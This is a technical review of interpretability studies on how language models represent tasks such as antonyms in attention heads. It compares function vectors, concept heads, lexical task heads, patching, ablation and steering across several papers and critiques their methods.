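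Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream on prompts with no solved examples. GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they used 100 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. When GPT-J continued an ordinary sentence such as 'The word "x" means', the antonym appeared 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

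Todd and colleagues describe function vectors as robust to the form of the prompt. They tried 20 templates with different labels and separators, and average accuracy without examples rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. Changing labels and separators alters a prompt much less than turning an open question into a multiple-choice one, so this result doesn't conflict with the later finding that function vectors differ between those two formats.

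*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) still selects heads this way but builds a separate function vector for each prompt instead of one average vector per task.

### Do the two scores select the same heads?

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head in four models twice, once by concept score and once by average indirect effect across all their concepts and formats. They counted how many heads were in the top K of both rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, this overlap would average K²/N in a model with N heads. The table gives this expected overlap in brackets.

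| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

No head was in the top five of both lists in any model. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that different heads make up concept vectors and function vectors, which is clearly right for the small sets of heads used in steering.

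An overlap of zero between the lists of 20 heads doesn't show that the two roles exclude each other, because two random lists of that length from Llama 3.1 70B would share no heads about 92% of the time. It shows only that a high concept score doesn't predict which few heads have the largest effects. In the top 100, the overlap is two to seven times what chance would give. In every model, independent random lists would overlap at least this much less than 2% of the time.

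Depth could explain much of this excess. Both scores tend to be high in similar layers, and two lists drawn from the same layers are more likely to share heads. If both top-100 lists were random draws from the same third of the layers, the expected overlaps would triple to about 29, 6, 38 and 6. The observed overlaps are 28, 6, 39 and 13, so only Qwen 2.5 72B would still have an unexplained excess. The real lists aren't strictly confined to a third of the layers, but the calculation shows that a fair comparison should draw random heads from matching layers.

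Most heads have an average indirect effect close to zero, and only a few have a sizeable one. The top 100 heads therefore include many with small effects, so overlap in this group is weak evidence that the same heads both encode the concept and drive the answer.

### Patching from one format into another

Ordinary patching could favour format-specific heads, because the clean and corrupted prompts have the same format. A head that only works in multiple choice could still score well on multiple-choice prompts. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues checked for this bias by computing the effects twice, once on English antonym prompts alone and once on English, French and multiple-choice prompts together. The top 100 heads from each computation had 89 in common. Some overlap was inevitable, since the second set of prompts also included English ones.

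In a better test, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) averaged head outputs from clean prompts in one format and copied them into corrupted prompts in another. For Llama 3.1 70B, the table shows the largest effect of any single head, and how many of the five heads with the largest effects were also in the usual top five for each type of vector.

| Copied from | Copied into | Largest effect | Function-vector heads | Concept heads |
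|---|---|---|---|---|
| French open | English open | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English open | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English open | French open | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French open | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English open | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French open | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The method found function-vector heads in all six directions but no concept heads in any of them. Head 18 in layer 31 was always among the top five. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads are the main causal mechanism in every format, even though their outputs depend on the format.

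The last two rows add little evidence, because no head had much effect on multiple-choice prompts. The model may often choose the right letter even on a corrupted prompt, since most of the wrong options are unrelated to the question word. That would leave little for a patched head to restore. The other four rows are good evidence that no concept head can restore the answer on its own.

### Removing hundreds of heads

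Ablation removes a head's output, usually by setting it to zero. Pinier and colleagues ablated heads in 17 models on their abstract-pattern task. They mainly wanted to know whether heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity matter for the answer, but they also removed heads in order of concept score and in order of average indirect effect. They estimated the indirect effects from gradients to save computation. In Llama 3.1 70B, 95% of the top 20 heads chosen this way were the same as those chosen by full patching.

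They removed more and more heads from the top of each list and measured accuracy on 200 English multiple-choice prompts. Removing enough heads of any kind damages a model, so they also removed the same numbers of heads in five random orders. The excess loss is the drop in accuracy from removing the top heads minus the average drop from the random removals.

Averaged over the 17 models, the excess loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function-vector heads, with 12.5% of all heads removed. For concept heads, it peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5% removed. In every model, removing heads by either ranking did more damage than removing them at random, on average over the first 30% of heads removed. For the most brain-like heads, the excess loss peaked at 12.8 points.

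Removing 125 function-vector heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level of random guessing among the four options. Removing 800 lowered it to zero.

These results suggest that concept heads contribute to the answer, though less than function-vector heads. But the sets of heads are far larger than those in the word-relation studies. In a model with 5,120 heads, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, whereas the concept vector of Llama 3.1 70B in the 2026 study uses five. The 20.7-point loss from removing a fifth of the heads is therefore weak evidence about the five with the highest scores. The task is also different, so the results don't show what antonym heads do.

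Pinier and colleagues also point out that the random sets match the concept heads in number but not in layer. This is a weakness because the highest-scoring concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B are close together in depth, and removing many heads from nearby layers may do more harm than removing the same number throughout the model.

Another result in their study suggests that a head's depth in the model matters a lot. Pinier and colleagues call heads novelty heads if they attend mainly to the element that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing the 800 heads closest to this profile in Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy by only 8 points, but removing just 130 novelty heads from around layers 16 to 35 lowered it by 15 points. Apart from size, the most obvious difference between the two sets is the depth of their heads.

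So part of the 20.7 points may reflect where the concept heads are rather than what they encode, and the same may be true of the 42.6 points. The difference between the two figures is probably more reliable than either one, because concept heads and function-vector heads tend to lie at similar depths, at least for word relations.

A model can also lose accuracy while still encoding the concept. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy when Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated elements. A classifier trained before the removal still identified the pattern from later concept heads on every prompt. The similarity matrices of those heads for the two response formats also agreed slightly better than before (0.427, up from 0.401).

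### Why patching and removal can disagree

Patching concept heads has almost no effect, while removing them does more damage than removing random heads. Both results can be right, because patching tests whether one head's normal output is enough to bring back the answer when the examples are misleading, and removal tests whether the model can do without a group of heads when the examples are good.

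Suppose five heads all send the same signal, and later layers give the right answer if at least three of them send it. On a corrupted prompt, none of the five sends it, so patching any one head has no effect. But removing all five on a clean prompt makes the model fail. A researcher would have to patch at least three heads at once to detect their role by patching.

The interventions also apply at different positions. Patching replaces a head's output only at the last token, whereas Pinier and colleagues remove a head by setting its output to zero at every token. A concept head may do something useful at the solved examples, such as passing information to later heads. Removing the head would disrupt this, but last-token patching and the concept score wouldn't detect it. Removing heads only at the last token would show how much of the damage comes from earlier positions.

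The disagreement can also go the other way, with heads that matter when patched but not when removed. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models everyday problems, such as where a painting is if it is north of Ali and he turns around. They used patching to search for two kinds of heads. Abstraction-sensitive heads changed the answer when their outputs were replaced with those from a prompt with a different relation, such as "south of". Content-sensitive heads did so when the other prompt had a different object, such as a mountain, even though the object shouldn't matter.

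Removing content-sensitive heads from Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. Results were similar across the study's 15 best models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models' human-like answers depend on matching familiar content, although the models also encode abstract relations.

The comparison has the same problem with layers, because content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can affect everything that follows. It also mainly measures how well a model reproduces human answers, including mistakes. Still, a separate research group using a different task also found that the heads that respond most to an abstract relation are not the ones whose removal has the largest effect.

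### Heads that oppose the answer

A group of heads can also seem unimportant because its members work against one another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in three small Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt labels four pairs of numbers A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model has to label a fifth pair. For example, if the rule is that pairs with a sum above 7 get A, then (3, 5) is labeled A and (1, 2) is labeled B. Wang used two families of rules, giving six combinations of model and task.

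Some of the heads that responded to the labels made the correct answer more likely (Wang calls these writers), while others, the cancellers, made it less likely. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In one case, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 (measured as a difference in log-probability), and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it unchanged, so a researcher who tested only the combined group would have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

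The models chose the right one of two possible answers only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time, so they had barely learned the task from the examples. Heads that oppose the right answer are less surprising in a model that is so often wrong. The heads' roles also changed with the task, as one group of cancellers from the number task supported the correct answer on antonym prompts.

Wang selected heads by their sensitivity to the labels, not by average indirect effect. The usual procedure keeps the heads with the largest positive average effects, so it excludes a head that consistently opposes the answer from a function vector. But the finding still matters for concept heads, because their effects are averages too. A head that raised the probability of correct antonyms by 0.1 and lowered that of correct synonyms by 0.1 would have an average effect of zero across the two relations. Reporting the effects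 for each relation separately would show whether they cancel in this way.

The results also depend on how the researcher removes a head. In one of the six combinations, setting the writers' outputs to zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%. When Wang replaced these outputs with their average over the task, accuracy rose to 63.4%. Setting the outputs to zero removed each head's constant contribution as well as the part that varied between prompts, and the later layers may have depended on the constant part. Pinier and colleagues used only zeros, so losing the constant part could also explain some of the damage in their study.

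### Steering with concept vectors

Steering tests whether the model responds to a concept vector at all. Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mix three examples of one relation, such as antonym, with two English-to-French translations. A similar prompt in the 2025 study pairs *indoor* with *outdoor* and *western* with *eastern*, but *noise* with *bruit* and *add* with *ajouter*. Models tend to continue with the French translation, and steering is meant to make them give the antonym instead.

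The researchers built a vector for each relation and format by averaging the selected heads' outputs over 50 prompts and adding them up. They then added the vector v to the residual stream at the last token:

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + αv

The best α was 10 in three of the models and 15 in Qwen 2.5 72B, so the model receives a much stronger signal than these heads normally produce. Steering shows that later layers can respond to the vector, but not that they respond at its normal strength.

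One prompt ends with *salty*. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigns a 49% probability to *sa*, the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to *sweet*. The table shows the token that gained most from each antonym vector.

| Vector from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open prompts | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| French open prompts | *su*, +31 points | *sweet*, +54 points |
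| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket, +53 points | *sweet*, +35 points |

The French function vector also raised *dou* by 27 points. These two fragments are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet.

This result comes from one prompt, and the researchers had tuned α and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across relations and models, when the vectors came from English open prompts, the same format as the test, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors. When the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts, concept vectors kept a positive effect more often than function vectors did, though not always. In the 2025 study, which used three heads instead of five in the 70B model and searched only three relations, neither kind of antonym vector had much effect when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

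The French bias of function vectors seems to reflect a general signal for a foreign language, and the rest of the prompt seems to determine which language. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

To measure consistency, the researchers steered each model with vectors from different formats and compared its predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In all four models, concept vectors produced a lower divergence between the predictions for English vectors and those for French or multiple-choice vectors. The advantage was larger for multiple choice than for French.

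But weak vectors have an advantage on this measure. A vector that did nothing would score a perfect 0, because the predictions would be the same whichever format it came from. Concept vectors generally have smaller effects, which could explain some of their consistency. The *salty* example suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because the English concept vector there was nearly as strong as the English function vector. A fairer comparison would scale both kinds of vector to have equal effects in English and then compare their consistency.

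Results also depend on how researchers build and add the vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two ways of using function-vector heads in Gemma 2 2B. On prompts without examples, adding each head's vector at that head's own layer gave an average score of 0.570, and adding a single summed vector gave 0.442. Tests that use a summed vector may therefore understate what a set of heads can do, and this could apply to concept heads too.

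### Steering in Spanish, and without examples

The concept vectors might encode "give an English antonym" instead of "antonym". To check, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. One prompt ends with *vivo* (alive), whose Spanish antonym is *muerto* (dead). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, not towards an English antonym or the English translation.

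Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original experiment, but concept vectors were again more consistent. This is the strongest evidence from steering that concept vectors separate the relation from the language. The vector seems to make the antonym task more likely, and the prompt determines the language of the answer.

Concept vectors work poorly when the prompt has no examples. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues report 50% for function vectors and 14% for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% and 2% in the 70B model. The comparison was uneven because the function vectors came from 20 heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one, while the concept vectors came from three in each. But the 2026 study used the same number of heads for both kinds of vector, and concept vectors still had minimal effect without examples.

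Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. This would also explain the patching results, because a corrupted antonym prompt doesn't contain the antonym relation for a concept head to strengthen.

### Clear structure in one layer, causal effect in another

Concept heads could also have little effect because a concept is easiest to detect where it no longer influences the answer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar mismatch for numbers. Cacioli gave six models sentences containing the numbers 4 to 20 and computed a dissimilarity matrix for every layer. One idealised matrix held the differences between the numbers' logarithms. Another added a fixed amount to every pair with one number below 10 and the other at 10 or above.

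In every model, the second matrix fitted better in all the layers he had chosen for the main test. So the models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their sizes alone would suggest, but they show no such jump at 15.

Cacioli then tested whether this boundary affects the behaviour of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each layer, he trained a linear probe to tell one-digit from two-digit numbers and added the probe's direction to the model's activations. He measured how much this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers is larger, and compared the change with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

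| Layer | Change in confidence | Change for random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The similarity structure was clearest near layer 23, but the effect there was less than a tenth of the effect at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that most influences the answer.

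The size of the added vector may exaggerate the difference between layers. Cacioli scaled it by the length of the probe's weights, which can vary between layers, and not by the size of the activations. If activations grow with depth, as they often do, a vector of the same size changes them proportionally less. Random directions also had a much weaker effect in later layers, which fits this explanation. Relative to random directions, layer 23 still had a substantial effect, about half that at layer 5.

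The causal test covers only one model and tests whole layers rather than individual heads. Still, it shows why searching for the clearest encoding can miss the components that drive the answer. A later layer may clearly encode a distinction that earlier layers have already used. Researchers could check whether the same is true of concept heads by patching earlier-layer heads with moderate concept scores as well as the highest-scoring heads.

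### Detection and execution, or a backup?

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations for why concept heads encode the relation so consistently but rarely affect the answer. Concept heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out. Or concept heads may belong to a backup circuit that works independently and matters only when the main one fails. Earlier studies found that language models can partly compensate for a missing component in this way.

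The two explanations predict different results when researchers remove each group alone and then both together. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Heads removed | Detection, then execution | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Concept heads | 60% | 90% |
| Function-vector heads | 30% | 60% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

If concept heads act through function-vector heads, removing the concept heads should hurt performance only while the function-vector heads are intact. If concept heads are instead a backup for function-vector heads, removing the concept heads should hurt performance only after the function-vector heads have been removed.

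The existing removal results fit the backup explanation poorly. Pinier and colleagues found that removing concept heads alone did more damage than random removal in all 17 models. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 125 function-vector heads also made accuracy collapse. If the two lists were unrelated, those 125 would include only about four of the 150 highest-scoring concept heads, so most of any backup should have remained, but it evidently couldn't do the task. However, these results come from abstract patterns and from removing large sets of heads without layer-matched controls, so a backup circuit for antonyms could still exist.

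The weak effect of concept vectors without examples seems to count against the first explanation. If function-vector heads respond to a signal such as "antonym", adding that signal should trigger them even without examples. The explanation could still hold if the signal affects where these heads attend. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, function-vector heads attended mainly to the answers in the solved examples. A concept vector might direct them towards the antonym examples in a mixed prompt, but a prompt without examples contains no such answers. Researchers could test this by adding a concept vector to a mixed prompt and checking whether function-vector heads shift their attention from the French words to the antonyms.

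The similar depth of the two groups limits how they can interact. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so a concept head can influence a function-vector head only if the function-vector head is in a later layer. Average depth doesn't show whether enough of the concept heads are in earlier layers than the function-vector heads.

A more direct test is to steer with one group of heads while removing the other. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports such an experiment on ABA and ABB sequences in Gemma 2 2B, though with function vectors instead of concept vectors. On prompts without examples, adding the function vector for the ABA rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing nine later heads that normally retrieve the answer token lowered this to 13%, while removing seven heads that normally predict the next role in the pattern lowered it only to 65%. So the vector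 largely replaced the role-predicting heads but depended on the retrieval heads to turn the rule into an answer.

The equivalent test for word relations would add an antonym concept vector to a mixed prompt while holding the outputs of the function-vector heads at their unsteered values. *Sweet* should gain little after *salty* if concept heads work through function-vector heads, but most of the 49-point gain should remain if concept heads affect the answer by a separate route.

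## Instructions and examples: is the task representation shared?

Every format in the word-relation searches, even the multiple-choice quiz, contains solved examples. A prompt can instead describe the task in words, such as "Create an opposing term", and give no examples, so the model doesn't have to infer the task. If a model has one internal encoding of "antonym", both kinds of prompt should produce it. Two groups of researchers compared the two kinds of prompt, partly in the same model, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

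### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function-vector method from examples to instructions. They used 50 datasets and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, eight of them Llama models. They used the much larger Llama 3.1 405B to generate instructions for these models from solved examples of each task, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task.

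The hard part is the corrupted prompt. With examples, a researcher can shuffle the answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced it with one of three uninformative texts of about the same length:

- tokens with about the same probabilities as those of the instruction, such as "Success bearings line example"
- the start of a Wikipedia passage, such as "The adult cattle egret"
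- an instruction for another task, such as "Change to past state"

An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, so a head that only signals "follow the instruction" should have little effect in the third comparison but could have a large effect in the other two. In practice, all three texts led to mostly the same heads, and the researchers averaged over the texts.

The researchers selected the 20 attention heads with the largest average effects, separately for examples and for instructions. On prompts with neither examples nor instructions, function vectors from the instruction heads raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets 85% with the instructions themselves and 8% without them.

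Example and instruction prompts shared only 7 of the 20 heads in the two 3B models, and 4 in the two Llama 3.1 8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions activate partly overlapping mechanisms rather than producing a common task representation through function vectors.

The overlap is still well above chance. Two random lists of 20 heads would share 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models and 0.4 in the 8B models. Even if both lists were drawn at random from the same third of the layers, they would share only 1.8 and 1.2 heads on average.

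It's harder to say how much overlap a fully shared mechanism would produce, because repeating a search with new prompts changes the list of heads somewhat. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that 7 to 10 of ten heads recurred in such a repeat, though the heads were chosen by a different, non-causal method. The overlap of 4 of 20 heads is low by that standard.

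A list of 20 heads may also capture less of the mechanism for instructions than for examples. In the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, the average effect of the top ten example heads was 2.7 to 6.5 times that of the top ten instruction heads. The researchers infer that the effect is spread across more heads when the model follows an instruction. If so, some of the overlap could lie below the top 20.

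Adding both vectors raised accuracy more than adding either one alone in three of these four models. This could mean that the vectors carry different information, but adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, and in some cases this worked at least as well as adding both. The control worked less well when they chose the best layer for each intervention, so the extra strength probably explains only part of the gain.

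Davidson and colleagues also built vectors by combining the heads for one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, with those heads' outputs on the other kind. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they used instruction heads with outputs from examples than when they did the reverse. They suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability, and that following instructions relies on heads that play a minor role in learning from examples.

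The study cites the heads' patching effects as further evidence. Instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than example heads have on instruction prompts. But the top heads' effects are larger on example prompts in general. The table, calculated from the study's figures, corrects for this by dividing each effect on a kind of prompt by the effect of the heads selected for that kind.

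| Model | Instruction heads on example prompts | Example heads on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25% | 28% |

On this measure, the asymmetry is reversed in all four models. The accuracy results still favour the researchers' interpretation, but the patching effects add little evidence for it.

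Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists. It could be in heads that function vectors leave out.

### Heads whose outputs describe the task

Yang and colleagues found a candidate by translating head outputs into words. After the last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier point, in this case to the output a of a single head:

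scores = W_U a

The highest-scoring tokens show which words the output favours. On the prompt "The antonym of push is", the top tokens for head 22 in layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct include *opposite* and *reverse*. When the prompt instead lists three pairs of opposites and then *push*, the same two words are among the head's top tokens. Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads. Their outputs describe the task rather than give the answer, which here would be *pull*.

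The same head can serve several tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 favours cities when the task is to name a capital, and companies when the task is to name a product's maker.

The study covers 17 tasks and 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers listed words that describe each task. A head counts as a lexical task head for one style of prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list in at least 10% of the prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

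To test whether these heads serve the same function in both styles, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled them up and copied them into bare prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had answered incorrectly. Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency instead of the capital, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. So the outputs carry information about the particular task, and later layers can use that information from either style.

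The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, though with stronger outputs than the heads normally produce.

The heads also produced longer output vectors on prompts that the model answered correctly. As prompts gained more examples, accuracy rose with the number of these heads or the length of their outputs in 14 of the 17 tasks. As with the concept scores, this correlation could arise because the task became clearer. Copying enlarged outputs from successful prompts into failed ones was a better test, and it corrected some of the answers. After the copying, more of the later heads that retrieve the answer also favoured the right word.

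Some failures came from ambiguous examples. One prompt pairs *Siri* with *Apple* and *Hwasong-6*, a missile, with *North Korea*, and the query is the *Bluesmobile*, a car from a film. The intended answer is its maker, *Dodge*, but the model output *America*. On prompts with the missile example, the "company" heads were less active and the "country" heads were more active than on unambiguous prompts.

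### How lenient is the criterion?

Random tokens would be very unlikely to meet this criterion, even though it requires only one matching token among ten, on one prompt in ten. The antonym list has fewer than ten tokens and the vocabulary has 128,000, so ten random tokens would include a match less than once in a thousand prompts.

A bigger risk is a head that favours much the same words whatever the task. Head 17 in layer 31, for example, has *wrong*, *such* and *same* among its top tokens on an antonym prompt, and *wrong*, *same* and *following* on a prompt that asks for the next item in a sequence. *Following* is on the list for "next item", so the second prompt counts as a match although the head's output has changed little. A head like this could pass in both styles and raise the overlap without responding to the task. Such heads can't be typical, because Yang and colleagues found that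 unrelated tasks often have different lexical task heads. Requiring a head to favour a task's words more often on that task than on others would exclude them.

"Shared" is also a loose description at this threshold. A head that matched on 90% of instruction prompts and 10% of example prompts would count as shared, but it would not with a threshold of 50%. Yang and colleagues varied all three settings and found fewer heads under stricter criteria. But this analysis measures the number of heads, not the overlap between styles, so it doesn't show whether the 73% would hold under a stricter criterion. The overlap could fall, or it could rise if the stricter criterion mainly removed unreliable heads.

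The choice of words seems to matter less, since alternative lists written by three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI led to comparable sets of heads.

For at least 11 of the 17 tasks, the words name the kind of answer rather than the relation: *city*, *company*, *French*, *currency*. A head that attends to *London* and *Seoul* in the examples could favour *cities* without encoding "capital of". The lists for "country of a park" and "country of a landmark" are nearly the same, so the criterion can't separate those two tasks. The antonym task is a better test because *opposite* describes the relation.

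Instructions also contain the task's name or a close synonym, which an attention head might pick up from the prompt. When the prompt contains only examples, the model has to infer the task from them. The two formats could therefore lead to the same task representation through different processes.

### Moving vectors between templates

A third study seems to favour a shared representation, but its prompts combine instructions and examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, including "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf extracted a vector from one template and added it to prompts in another. Testing six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families gave 4,032 combinations of model, task, source template and target template.

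Nadaf computed these function vectors by averaging the residual stream over 15 prompts with five examples each and subtracting the average for the same prompts without examples, instead of summing the outputs of selected heads. The table shows some results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The steering figures use the best layer and strength, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
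|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Capital of a country | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most vectors worked nearly as well on other templates. Nadaf also sorted the templates into four styles: natural sentences, symbols, questions and formal statements. In the same model, average accuracy was 42.4% when the source and target templates had the same style and 43.8% when they didn't, and no model showed a significant difference. When transfer failed, it was usually because the source template had produced a weak vector, which did poorly even on its own template.

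But nearly every template states the task, so the target prompt already specifies it before the vector is added. The subtraction also removes much of the template's own contribution. The resulting vector captures the effect of adding examples to a prompt that already names the task, and part of that effect may be a general signal to answer with a single word. Adding the plural vector to antonym prompts would test this. If it raised antonym accuracy almost as much as the antonym vector does, the transfer would be weak evidence for a shared encoding of "antonym".

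In a harder comparison, Davidson and colleagues tested vectors from examples on prompts with no examples or instructions, and vectors from instructions on prompts with shuffled examples. Both kinds did worse on these prompts than in their own setting, especially the instruction vectors.

Nadaf's results also show why similar effects don't imply similar vectors. Knowing which task a vector came from explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy. Adding the cosine similarity between the source and target templates' vectors raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. Likewise, the similar patching effects Yang and colleagues found for instructions and examples don't show that the heads' outputs point in the same direction. The matching words are better evidence, since both outputs must favour the same tokens, but they describe only part of each output.

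Function vectors are much less readable than the outputs of lexical task heads. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as *deo* and *oman*. Nadaf's numerical measure checks for correct answers among the top 50 tokens, not for words that describe the task, so it doesn't directly test whether the vectors contain the kind of information Yang and colleagues found.

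The model may use the two kinds of representation in successive steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors worked best at around layer 11 on average, while the lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues list for antonyms in the Instruct version are in layers 13 to 31. An unreadable vector could therefore cause later heads to promote the word *opposite*. Researchers could test this by adding the vector and applying the logit lens to those heads.

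### Why the selection criterion matters

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 20% of the attention heads chosen in one study were the same for instructions and examples, compared with 73% in the other. The studies differ mainly in how the researchers chose the heads. Both used the same model, and Davidson and colleagues also recorded head outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, so neither the model nor the focus on correct answers explains the gap.

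| Criterion | Which heads qualify | Same heads for instructions and examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect (Davidson and colleagues) | The 20 with the largest average effects over all tasks | 4 of 20 |
| Readable words (Yang and colleagues) | Any head that passes the threshold for a given task | 73% on average |
| Similarity (Opiełka and colleagues) | Those with the highest concept scores over all relations | Not tested |

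Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted shared heads. A head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions doesn't count as shared when comparing top-20 lists, but it could pass a threshold in both styles. Davidson and colleagues also pooled all tasks into one list, while Yang and colleagues made a separate list for each task. Ranking the lexical task heads by how often they match and comparing the top 20 would make the two figures easier to compare.

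The criteria also select for different things. Patching one head at a time can miss heads that duplicate one another's signal. The word lists specify in advance what the encoding should look like, and they are the same for both prompt styles. If a head encoded "antonym" in one direction for examples and another for instructions, and neither direction translated into words, it would appear in neither style's list of heads and so couldn't lower the 73%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such representations.

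Yang and colleagues compared the heads they identified with function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the two groups were largely separate. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, because the heads with the largest causal effects mostly differ between instructions and examples, while another group produces task words in both.

Heads that score high on one criterion often don't score high on another. Pinier and colleagues also scored each head by how closely its similarity structure matched human brain recordings. These brain scores had almost no correlation with the patching effects (0.017 on average across the 17 models). Their correlation with the concept scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models. A claim that the heads for a task are shared, causal or human-like is hard to interpret unless it states how the heads were chosen.

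Instructions would be a good held-out format for testing the concept heads that Opiełka and colleagues found. A researcher could record those heads on instruction prompts for the same seven relations and compute the concept score using only pairs of one instruction prompt and one example prompt.

No published work appears to compare vocabulary-readable heads with heads selected by RSA. Both groups overlap little with function-vector heads, but this doesn't suggest that they are the same heads, since a list of 20 heads out of 1,024 overlaps little with most other groups. The two groups could easily differ. A head that favours *opposite* on antonym prompts but no consistent word on other prompts would have a low concept score, and a head with a high concept score might encode all seven relations in directions that match no words.

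A first comparison would take very little work, because the concept vector in Llama 3.1 8B is the output of a single head. One could apply the logit lens to that head on antonym prompts to see whether it promotes *opposite*, then repeat this with instructions, French examples and multiple-choice questions to see whether it promotes the same words.

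## Invariance across languages

Translating a prompt changes it less than turning it into a quiz question does. The concept vectors in the word-relation studies also varied a little less between languages than between question types, with mean cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. But a translated prompt still differs from the original in several ways, and an attention head could respond to any of them.

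### What changes with the language

The English and French versions of a word usually have different tokens, and often different numbers of them. *LinguaMap* (2026) warns that this mismatch adds noise to token-by-token comparisons. Averaging representations over all token positions avoids the problem but hides differences between tokens.

Searches for concept heads avoid this problem differently, by recording only at the last token. The Spanish antonym prompt that Opiełka and colleagues show keeps the English labels Q and A, so it ends with the same colon as an English prompt.

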